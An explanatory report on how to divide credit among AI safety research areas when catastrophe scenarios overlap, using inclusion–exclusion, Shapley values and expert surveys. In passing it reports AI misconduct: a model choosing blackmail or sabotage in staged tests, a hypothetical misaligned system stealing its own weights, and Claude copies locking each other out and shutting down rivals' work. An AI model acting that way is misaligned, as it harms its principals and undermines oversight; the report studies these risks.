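# Dividing credit among AI safety research areas when catastrophe scenarios overlap

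## What is being compared, and for which decision

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of the field deals with the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Funders and researchers divide this work into areas, which they compare because money and trained people are scarce. A foundation has to decide how much to give to technical research and how much to policy. A graduate student usually has to pick one area.

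A common way to compare research areas is to list the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and treat that probability as a measure of how much the matching research matters. If an AI system escaping human control looks three times as likely as terrorists using AI to build a pathogen, research on controlling AI looks three times as important as research on stopping terrorists from using it. This inference fails when one future fits two scenarios, or when several kinds of work would each have averted the same catastrophe.

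### Four research areas

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, including in situations nobody foresaw during training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied an Anthropic language model that sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in staged tests. They trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI assistant resisted such temptations, but this lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

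Governance covers the laws, company rules and international agreements that limit how people build and use AI, and the means of checking compliance. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rival powers could sustain a verified pause in developing the most advanced systems. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can catch up and the less time its rival has to respond. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement is sustainable for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how to check that states honour limits on research as well as on chips.

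Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems acting for different people or organisations interact. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). They point out that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. For example, two armies with perfectly obedient AI systems could still end up at war. In June 2026 a group of funders offered researchers up to $10 million for work on large populations of agents. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the money is for realistic testbeds, the science of agent networks, secure protocols for identity and commitment, and methods of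 oversight. Much of this research is preparation, because most groups of agents today still work for a single owner, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* acknowledges.

Misuse prevention aims to stop people from deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that detect such requests, and restrict who may use which model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead confined a model's knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code to separate modules. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training the model on that material. The method is preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to the models it sells.

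This report compares research areas, whereas lists of risks are usually organized by cause, and the cause of a catastrophe need not match the work that would have averted it. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, sorts risks by who or what is responsible: people who misuse a system, a system whose behaviour nobody intended, or diffuse interactions between AI and the rest of society. It puts harm from several AIs interacting under misalignment, though cooperative AI research might have prevented that harm. Governance has no category to itself but could be relevant to all three.

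### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" here means an existential catastrophe, a loss from which humanity never recovers. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, uses a standard definition of existential risk: a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A stable worldwide dictatorship could qualify even if nobody died. The word is also used more broadly to include global catastrophic risks, which by CeSIA's rough threshold threaten the lives of at least a tenth of the world's population.

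Philosophers dispute exactly how to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, meaning the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability. A world that could still flourish but almost certainly won't has lost expected value but not potential. The choice of definition can affect a comparison of research areas. For example, if only extinction counts, governance work gets no credit for helping to avert permanent dictatorship.

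Such comparisons usually use total existential risk, the probability that an existential catastrophe occurs. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Total existential risk* explains that this measure assumes catastrophes differ in how probable they are, but not in how bad. The defence is that extinction and permanent collapse, for example, are both so much worse than a flourishing future that the difference between them hardly matters. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) makes the related point that once one such catastrophe has happened, it matters much less which others happen too. This is why the measure is the chance of at least one catastrophe, rather than a sum of separate losses for each.

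Treating all catastrophes as equally bad makes the arithmetic possible, because only probabilities matter, but the EA Forum entry describes two things this leaves out. First, a future full of astronomical suffering would be far worse than an empty one, so work that prevents it deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it. Second, some technologies, most obviously AI, raise the risk of catastrophe but also raise the value of the future if all goes well, and a measure of risk alone omits that benefit.

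A larger omission is that total risk does not measure how good the future would be if no catastrophe occurred. Forethought gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make every future year of civilisation 5% less valuable. If a future without catastrophe is worth 1 and a future with one is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the world government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. The world government lowers total risk but makes the world worse in expectation. The omission would be harmless if nearly all futures were either excellent or close to worthless, whatever anyone did, but Forethought argues that they are not. It probably matters most for governance, because measures that concentrate power can lower risk while also making the futures without catastrophe less valuable.

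### One catastrophe, two areas

Suppose that neither alignment nor governance succeeds, and that 10 of 100 equally likely futures then end in a catastrophe that success in either area would have averted. Successful alignment research would have made the AI system that took control safe, while governments could have stopped the project before the system existed. Advocates of each area can truthfully say that success in their area would remove a 10% risk. Adding the two claims gives 20 futures because it counts the same 10 twice.

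A scenario's label can hide the fact that more than one research area could have prevented it. If the list of scenarios calls these futures "misaligned AI takes control", a reader will tend to assign all 10% to alignment. If it calls the same futures "reckless race between states", the reader will tend to assign all 10% to governance. A scenario's probability measures how often something goes wrong. It doesn't measure which areas could have prevented it, or at what cost.

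The probability of a union is the chance that at least one of several things is true. Suppose a list contains two catastrophe descriptions, each fitting 10% of futures, and 6% of futures fit both. Adding the two probabilities counts the shared 6% twice, so the probability of the union is 10 + 10 − 6 = 14%. Total existential risk is the probability of the union of all the catastrophes on the list.

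A conditional probability is the chance that one thing is true among the cases where another is true. Out of every 100 futures, 10 fit the "reckless race" description, and 6 of those 10 also fit the "misaligned AI" one, so the probability of misaligned AI given a reckless race is 60%.

The correction for overlap can be large even when the probabilities are small, because AI scenarios often share causes. If two 10% risks are independent, both occur in only 1% of futures, and the probability of at least one is 19%, close to the sum of 20%. But if the two scenarios describe exactly the same futures, that probability is only 10%.

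A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent. This definition can give odd totals when several agents are involved. In one of Sempere's examples, two donors each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. The project fails without either donor, so each has an impact of 15, and their impacts add up to 30. The total can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus at about the same time, so each has an impact of zero because the other would still have supplied it. The impact of alignment likewise depends on what one holds fixed about governance, since successful alignment saves 10 futures if governance has failed but none if it has succeeded.

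Conditional probabilities can mislead anyone who reads them as counterfactuals. Suppose governments pause AI development in 50 of 100 futures, and catastrophe occurs in 10% of the paused futures and 50% of the others. Suppose alignment research doesn't affect these rates, but researchers have more time during a pause, so they succeed in 40 of the paused futures and 10 of the others. Catastrophe then occurs in 9 of the 50 futures in which alignment succeeds (4 paused, 5 not) and 21 of the 50 in which it fails, so its probability is 18% given success and 42% given failure. The pause accounts for all of this 24-point gap, though a reader might well credit it to alignment research.

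In practice the two kinds of work are likely to help each other. In Gan's model, a pause removes the danger that comes from training ever stronger systems. Safety research continues during the pause, and a year of it multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36. Because the pause gives researchers time to do this work, it would be hard to say whether the pause or the research should get credit for a catastrophe averted in year three, though for some purposes the credit doesn't need to be divided.

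### Three decisions

People want numbers for research areas for at least three purposes, and the purposes call for different numbers.

A donor with a modest gift, or a researcher choosing what to do next year, can take everyone else's effort as given. They can then compare how much total risk would fall if their contribution went to one area rather than another. That depends on how much the extra effort would improve that area's chance of success, and on whether work in other areas is likely to avert the same catastrophes anyway. In the earlier example, either alignment or governance would save the same 10 futures. More alignment work adds little there if governments are almost sure to stop the project, but it could matter in all 10 if they are almost sure to fail, even though the scenario's probability is the same in both cases.

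A foundation or government that pays for most of a field can't treat the rest of the field's spending as fixed, because its own spending on governance changes what its spending on alignment is worth. It has to compare whole budgets by estimating the total risk that would remain under each. People divide budgets badly even in simple cases. Elga and colleagues asked 783 participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks so as to minimise the chance of any disaster. On average, the participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

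Those risks deserve more because the chances of surviving independent risks multiply. With survival chances of 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%. These figures are extreme, and Elga, discussing the paper online, agreed that the effect is modest when each survival chance is above 90%. With chances of 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth only 10% more than the same improvement to the second. The advice to show decision-makers complete budgets, each with its total risk, seems sound even if the effect is modest.

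However, the experiment assumes that each project lowers exactly one risk, while research areas can lower several. In *What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?*, a contributor to the LessWrong forum conceded that such a model leaves out interventions that lower several risks at once, and suggested starting from the interventions instead of the catastrophes. That seems the better starting point for governance, which could avert accidents, wars and misuse.

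The third purpose is to give credit afterwards. A funder reviewing a decade of grants, or a committee awarding a prize, wants to divide an achievement among the people who brought it about, and the shares should add up to the whole. Counterfactual impact doesn't work for this. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* warns that actors who each judge themselves by it can count the same benefit twice. The best-known rule whose shares add up is the Shapley value, which averages an area's contribution over every order in which the areas could have been added. Nobody sees an averted catastrophe, so even the size of the achievement is an estimate.

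A fair division of credit can still be a poor guide to where the next grant should go. If alignment and governance both succeeded in 10 possible futures, and either alone would have prevented catastrophe, splitting the credit equally would be reasonable. But another dollar for either would do nothing in those futures.

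## Listing the scenarios and finding the overlaps

Expert surveys can provide probabilities for a list of scenarios. Whether it makes sense to add up those probabilities depends on how the survey's list is constructed and how its question is worded.

### Five scenarios in 2020

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been the one:

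- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world ("Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book).
- Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
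- Developments in AI make a war between humans so much worse that it ends in existential catastrophe.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

A sixth option, "other", covered all remaining scenarios and received the largest share, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. None of the five named scenarios stood out. Their medians were between 10% and 12.5%, and their means were between 15% and 18%.

Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and almost every respondent gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

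Medians also don't add up. Respondents were dividing up 100%, but the six medians come to at most 82.5%, so using them as shares leaves out more than a sixth of the probability. The median total for the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals was 50%, but the separate medians for those three come to at most 37.5%. The means are safer, though they can add up to slightly more than 100%. Each mean comes from a slightly different group, since respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

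All these figures are shares of a total probability that the questionnaire did not specify. Someone who thinks AI has an 8% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and gives war a share of 12.5%, believes that the war scenario has a 1% chance of happening. It was also unclear what counted toward the total, which included any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to cover a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if built in time.

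When scenarios are given shares of a total, each catastrophe is counted once, provided none fits two scenarios. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote exclusions into two of their scenario descriptions. The scenario about easily measured goals excluded futures that also fitted either of the first two scenarios, and the misuse scenario excluded misuse in a war that AI had made possible. The war scenario named deliberate human actions as the immediate cause, which separates it from most takeovers by AI systems. Respondents could still disagree about which scenario fits if two states at war deliberately hand their weapons to AI systems and the systems then seize control. The researchers later acknowledged that the survey was weak on mutual exclusivity.

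### Twenty-four risks in 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) covers a much longer list, of 24 risks. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel first answered in September 2025 and could revise in October and November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts rating each risk varies from 34 to 163.

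The experts assessed the risks one at a time. According to the research group MIT FutureTech, the question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" the named risk between 2025 and 2030. The experts answered by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm. They were asked to assume business as usual, meaning that governments and companies would continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI.

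The lowest level, negligible, covers at most minor injuries or a loss of less than $10,000. Minor harm involves no deaths, substantial harm up to 99, and severe harm up to a million. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or something comparable in another area, such as a global collapse of democracy. The scale covers ten areas of harm, and experts had to use the highest level that applied in any of them.

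This is a far lower bar than existential catastrophe. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a $100,000 salary for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that went well overall. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi figures are therefore unsuitable for calculating existential risk, but they show how much a carefully made list can overlap.

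The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, and all 24 more than 5%. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | AI systems able to deceive, design weapons, attack computers or spread themselves |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | People using AI to develop or use weapons, including malware |
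| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | Power and wealth concentrating among those who control powerful AI |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | A race between developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | AI systems that unintentionally spread falsehoods |

The intervals are so wide that the order means little. Which five are chosen also depends on the measure. For example, misalignment had about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm, which was higher than the chance for false information, but its average severity was lower.

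### One future, four entries

The definition of dangerous capabilities covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions, so it includes much of what the list also calls weapons or misalignment. Saeri and colleagues accept in a footnote that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, but they describe the 24 categories in their supplement as mutually exclusive by design.

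This seems to result from where the categories came from. MIT's AI Risk Repository collected 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 earlier frameworks and filed each one under the heading that suited it best. Each description therefore appears only once, but a single event can still fit two headings, and the experts were estimating the probability of events. They considered each risk separately, so the question didn't tell them to leave out a catastrophe they had already counted elsewhere.

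The list also mixes causes with outcomes. The website for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* groups competitive dynamics and governance failure with inequality and environmental harm. A race between companies kills people only by leading to an unsafe system or a new weapon, which usually has its own entry. Some panellists also treated these entries as causes of other harms. One revised their scores because they thought many severe scenarios stem from competition, for example when developers cut corners on safety. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm, reasoning that it directly causes races and unsafe deployment.

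Suppose governments fail to regulate AI, two companies race each other, one of them releases a model without proper safeguards, and a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen that kills two million people. This scenario falls under governance failure, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons, so experts would count it four times even if they answered every question correctly.

### From 24 probabilities to one total

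Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six above 5% add up to more than 18 × 10 + 6 × 5 = 210%. Replacing the 10% minimum with the five figures from the table raises the sum to about 250%. No probability can exceed 100%, so some of these risks must overlap.

The sum is the average number of entries on the list that turn out catastrophic per possible future, which is at least 2.1. It isn't the chance of a catastrophe. Even if every possible future contained a catastrophe, the average one would fit two or more entries.

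The chance of at least one catastrophe, the union of all 24, must lie between two bounds:

largest single probability ≤ chance of at least one ≤ sum of the probabilities, or 100% if the sum is greater

Here the lower bound is 21.5%. This is the total if the risks are completely nested, so that every other catastrophe on the list happens only in futures where dangerous capabilities also cause one. The upper bound is 100%. If the risks were independent, the total would be one minus the product of the chances of escaping each one. At the minimum values, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 89%.

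The 24 numbers are thus compatible with any probability of catastrophe from one in five to certainty. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer that at least one catastrophe is likely. They did not ask the panel for that probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. Shared causes would make the probability of at least one catastrophe lower than independence implies, but the data don't show by how much.

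The bounds strictly apply only to the beliefs of one person, or of a group whose members all answered the same questions. Only 34 experts in the panel claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency, so the 24 averages don't describe the complete view of any one person or group. The averages may also be too high. As Saeri and colleagues concede, specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

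Reductions in risk have the same problem. The experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm then fell by 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons, 10 for competitive dynamics and 8 for misalignment. These reductions add up to 37 points. But if the four risks are completely nested both with and without the precautions, their combined risk falls by only about 10 points, from 22% to 12%. In that case, a funder who added the reductions would overstate the benefit nearly fourfold.

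### Correcting for overlap

Anyone who knows how much the scenarios overlap can calculate the total exactly. The rule is called inclusion–exclusion. For two scenarios A and B it is the sum already used for the reckless race and the misaligned AI:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For three scenarios the rule is longer:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

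The last term corrects for futures that fit all three scenarios. Adding the single probabilities counts each of these futures three times, and subtracting the pairwise overlaps removes it three times, so we add the triple overlap to count it once.

Dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons (21.0%) and competitive dynamics (16.6%) add up to 59.1%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that dangerous capabilities and weapons share 12% of futures, dangerous capabilities and competition share 10%, weapons and competition share 8%, and 6% of futures fit all three. The share of futures that fit at least one of the three is then 59.1 − 30 + 6 = 35.1%.

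Knowing the pairwise overlaps removes most of the uncertainty about the total. With only the three single probabilities, the total could be anything from 21.5% to 59.1%. Once the pairwise overlaps are known, the triple overlap can be at most 8%, the smallest of them. It must also be at least 1.4%, because competition's overlaps with the other two scenarios, 10% and 8%, add up to 18%, while competition itself has a probability of only 16.6%. The total is therefore between 30.5% and 37.1%, which is close enough for most purposes.

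A list of 24 risks has 276 pairs, and the full formula has more than 16 million terms. People who want a usable list therefore have three options: give each future a single label, build a tree with mutually exclusive branches, or ask experts about the overlaps that matter most.

### One label per future

The quickest fix is a rule that assigns each catastrophe to one main cause. The exclusions in the 2020 survey worked this way, since a misuse of AI in a war counted only as war. The shares then add up to the right total, but the size of each share depends on the rule.

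The illustrative figures above show how much can depend on the order in which someone checks the categories. One person checks each future for dangerous capabilities first, then for weapons, then for competition, and files it under the first that fits. Another does the same in the opposite order.

| Order of checking | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons | Competition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
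| Capabilities, weapons, competition | 21.5% | 9.0% | 4.6% | 35.1% |
| Competition, weapons, capabilities | 5.5% | 13.0% | 16.6% | 35.1% |

The two people agree about every possible future and the total. But one thinks dangerous capabilities matter almost five times as much as competition, while the other thinks competition matters three times as much.

"Main cause" has several reasonable meanings, so studying a scenario more closely won't settle which cause is the main one. In the pathogen story, the earliest cause is weak regulation and the most immediate one is a terrorist. Filing the scenario by its earliest cause makes governance look important, while filing it by its most immediate cause favours misuse prevention. A single label is good enough for estimating the total risk, but it's a poor basis for ranking research areas because the ranking may only reflect the filing rule.

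### A tree of exclusive branches

A tree replaces the filing rule with a series of questions, each of which divides the remaining possibilities in two. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes one that a team built at AI Safety Camp 2026, a part-time research programme. The user first picks an event and a period, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years. The tree then has four branching points:

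1. Does AI make the event more likely?
2. If it does, does most of the danger come from a single AI system or from several?
3. If it comes from a single system, does that system have an internal model of the danger? A simple missile-warning system with the power to launch a retaliation would not.
4. If it has such a model, does it expect the danger to come about?

Every possible world ends up in exactly one of five places. The user estimates how likely each branch is and how likely the event is within it, and the website multiplies and adds. At the first branching point, with A standing for worlds in which AI makes the event E more likely, the sum is

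P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A)

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to worlds where AI raises the danger, and splits that chance equally between single-system and many-system worlds. They put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in single-system worlds, 10% in many-system worlds, and 2% in worlds where AI doesn't raise the danger. The three kinds of world contribute 8%, 4% and 0.4%, so the total is 12.4%, with nothing counted twice.

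The website also has a sensitivity tool, which calculates how fast the total changes as each number changes (the derivative). In this example, many-system worlds have a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so raising the chance of catastrophe in them from 10% to 15% raises the total by 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points. A related tool compares two people's trees. In Herrington's illustration, the same change from 10% to 15% would move one person's total 2.2 points towards the other's, which implies that this person thinks many-system worlds are 2.2 / 5 = 44% likely.

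These derivatives show which of a person's beliefs most affect their total, but not which research is most valuable. The tool changes one number and holds the rest fixed, whereas an enforceable treaty or a breakthrough in alignment would probably change several at once. The website's treatment of uncertainty has the same limitation. Users can enter ranges, and one of the two available methods draws values from each range independently. But someone who has underestimated how hard alignment is has probably set several branches too low, so the real uncertainty is wider than the program reports.

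Sorting worlds by where most of the danger lies makes the branches exclusive, but it can hide or misplace risks. If one system accounts for 55% of the danger and a dozen others for the rest, the world counts as a single-system world, and the tree doesn't show the part that cooperative AI research might have addressed. The first branching point also sorts worlds rather than catastrophes, so in a world where AI raises the overall danger, a natural pandemic that wipes out humanity counts towards the AI branch. People who misuse AI have no branch of their own, so the tree doesn't show how much risk misuse prevention addresses.

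Readers of the post mostly objected to the questions. One thought it basically irrelevant whether the AI has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted to know how fast AI would advance, whether current alignment techniques would keep working, and whether governments would take the risk of extinction seriously. Another said the last two branching points had no bearing on a forecast, and that the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a strong treaty banning dangerous development mattered far more. A third wanted to treat misaligned superintelligence separately from specialised systems.

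The team replied that people commonly use "AI" to include old-fashioned programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and that a system with some idea of what it is doing poses a different kind of danger from one that has none. They also admitted that any structure meant for everyone will contain parts that are essential to some people and meaningless to others.

The objectors seem to be right if the aim is to compare research areas. Alignment work could change whether alignment techniques hold up, and governance work could change whether states sign a treaty. It's much less clear which area gains if a dangerous system turns out to have expected the damage it did. Still, a branch that has to cover everything the other branch leaves out can reveal neglected scenarios. The tree's makers hadn't thought much about powerful and otherwise aligned systems that cause a catastrophe by mistake, and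 they considered this significantly more likely after building the tree.

### Asking about the overlaps

Experts could instead keep the familiar list and estimate the overlaps directly. For example, a panel might estimate the share of futures with a catastrophic AI-enabled attack in which competition between developers would also count as a cause. Multiplying that share by the probability of such an attack gives the overlap.

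Asking the Delphi panel about every pair of risks would add 276 questions, which is too many. The experts already had to rate each risk under two sets of assumptions, as well as the vulnerability of 14 sectors and seven kinds of organisation or person. Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad partly to spare them more questions. But the five risks in the table form only ten pairs, which a panel could manage.

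It would have helped even more to ask the panel how likely at least one of the listed catastrophes is, but nobody did. The answer would give the total probability of catastrophe without inclusion–exclusion, and it would also measure the overlap. The listed probabilities sum to at least 210%, so if the panel had said 60%, the average future with a catastrophe would fit at least 210 / 60 = 3.5 entries.

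People are probably bad at such estimates, and the wording of a list can change the probabilities they give, but some mistakes are easy to catch. The probability of two scenarios overlapping can't be higher than that of the less likely one, and the total probability can't be lower than that of the most likely entry. An organiser can return to the experts any answers that break these rules, and a Delphi study has further rounds for this.

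It may be more practical to describe each future by several features than to estimate overlaps between labels. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls the existing ways of categorising catastrophic risks "fairly subjective" and describes six common risks along seven dimensions. These include whether anyone intended the harm, whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether one agent or several were involved, and whether it came about directly or as a side effect of an earlier change. The future with the pathogen can then be described as an intentional attack by a human using an AI system that competitors had rushed to release, rather than as only a race or only an attack.

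Applying Chin's dimensions still takes judgement. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, which is hard to believe of an engineered pandemic. But the dimensions have a practical advantage, because Chin attaches countermeasures to them. For intentional harm, these include checking who a company's customers are, and for harm from several agents, mapping how the agents interact. A funder needs to know which research areas could have averted each possible catastrophe, and a list of countermeasures is closer to that.

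## Recording which research would avert which catastrophe

To compare research areas, a funder can take each catastrophic future and ask which areas' success would have averted it. Futures with the same answer form a world type. For example, the terrorist's pathogen fits four of the 24 risks in the Delphi survey but belongs to only one world type, in which success in either governance or misuse prevention would have been enough. Because each future belongs to exactly one world type, the types don't overlap and their probabilities add up to the total risk.

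A record of which research would avert a catastrophe has to cover combinations of areas. If alignment and governance were the only areas, an avertable catastrophe would fit one of four patterns: only alignment averts it, only governance averts it, either suffices, or both are needed. With four areas there are 166 possible patterns, even assuming that success in an additional area never makes things worse. Most of these are so improbable that a usable table needs rows for only a few of them.

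### The running example

An averting table lists the world types, the probability of each, and the research areas whose success would have averted catastrophe there. The numbers in the table below are invented. In the baseline, none of the four areas succeeds and the risk of existential catastrophe is 20%. One point is one percentage point, or one in every 100 equally likely futures.

| | World type | Points | What would have averted it |
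|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A misaligned system takes control | 4 | Alignment |
| 2 | A developer in a race releases a misaligned system | 6 | Alignment or governance (either suffices) |
| 3 | Individually well-behaved systems fall into ruinous conflict | 3 | Cooperative AI or governance (either suffices) |
| 4 | A user makes a pandemic with AI help | 2 | Misuse prevention |
| 5 | Someone carries out an attack with a stolen model | 2 | Misuse prevention or governance (either suffices) |
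| 6 | Developers would adopt a safe method only under rules | 3 | Alignment and governance (both needed) |
| | Total | 20 | |

An ordinary list of scenarios would probably combine the first two rows as "misaligned AI takes control". In the first row, the developer was careful and obeyed strict rules, but nobody knew how to make the system safe. In the second, the developer skipped tests that would have revealed the problem, so rules that left time for testing would have averted the catastrophe. A single entry worth 10 points would hide that governance could have averted 6 of them.

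The two misuse rows differ in a similar way. The company whose user caused a pandemic had met every legal requirement, but its safeguards failed. For the stolen model, rules could have forced the company to guard it better, or misuse researchers could have removed the dangerous knowledge before the theft.

In the last row, if only alignment researchers succeed, they find a safe method, but competing companies don't use it because it is slow and expensive. If only governments succeed, they can enforce rules but have no safe method to require.

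For any set S of research areas, v(S) is the risk removed if the areas in S succeed and the others don't:

v(S) = risk if no area succeeds − risk if the areas in S succeed

To calculate it, add up the points of every world type that success in those areas would avert:

- v({alignment}) = 4 + 6 = 10
- v({governance}) = 6 + 3 + 2 = 11
- v({alignment, governance}) = 4 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 18

The first two values add up to 21, which is more than the total risk. This sum counts the 6 points from the race twice and leaves out the 3 points that need both areas, so the correct figure for the pair is 21 − 6 + 3 = 18. The six rows determine v(S) for all 16 possible sets of areas. If all four areas succeed, v(S) is 20 and no risk remains. This is a simplification, because a real table would need another row for catastrophes that none of the four areas could avert.

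### When either area is enough

The closest published parallel to world types is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They group risks by the kind of work that would reduce them. The groups are misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks (those that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems). Shah and colleagues say that the groups overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In such cases, they recommend using the precautions against both misuse and misalignment.

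That is sensible advice for a developer, but it leaves out how the precautions combine. An aligned system wouldn't have attempted the theft, and good security would have stopped the criminal, so either would have been enough. An averting table has to record that either is enough, because the list of precautions would be the same for a catastrophe that could be averted only by both together.

The pattern depends on how the causes combine. If a catastrophe happens only when two things go wrong together, fixing either one averts it. If each would cause a catastrophe by itself, both need fixing. An argument by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, contains both patterns. They think humans will lose control of AI if two conditions hold. Society must be vulnerable, meaning that some system has enough ability, resources and permissions to cause the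 loss. There must also be a trigger, which can be either misalignment or a malfunction unrelated to the system's goals. In symbols:

loss of control = vulnerable AND (misaligned OR malfunctioning)

no loss of control = not vulnerable OR (not misaligned AND not malfunctioning)

Stix and colleagues illustrate malfunctions with early language models that explained the word "distribute" when asked about one odd string of letters, because the string was so rare. A similar fault in a system that runs a power grid or an army could be disastrous, even if the system had exactly the goals its developers intended. Solving alignment would therefore not avert every loss of control. Limits on where companies deploy a system, which tools it can use and what it may do would remove the vulnerability whatever the trigger, so governance might avert loss of control from both malfunction and misalignment.

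However, Stix and colleagues expect economic and military pressure to erode such limits. They also argue that once society is vulnerable, it will probably lose control sooner or later, since nobody can rule out every malfunction in advance. They don't estimate how likely this is or how long it would take. Their argument helps decide what would avert a loss of control, but not how many points the row should get.

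The race in the second row of the running example also has two causes that must combine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, observes that competitive pressures can worsen misalignment by encouraging companies to rush systems out. A company that knew how to align its system could rush safely, while one under less pressure might have time to notice the misalignment.

### Conflict between well-behaved systems

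Alignment gets no credit for the third row because each system in it already does what its owner wants. Hammond and colleagues show on a small scale how such systems can still fail together. They trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules, which differ on which side drivers should pull over to for an emergency vehicle. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

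Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had conflicting goals. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose, locked one another out of accounts, and wrote software that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

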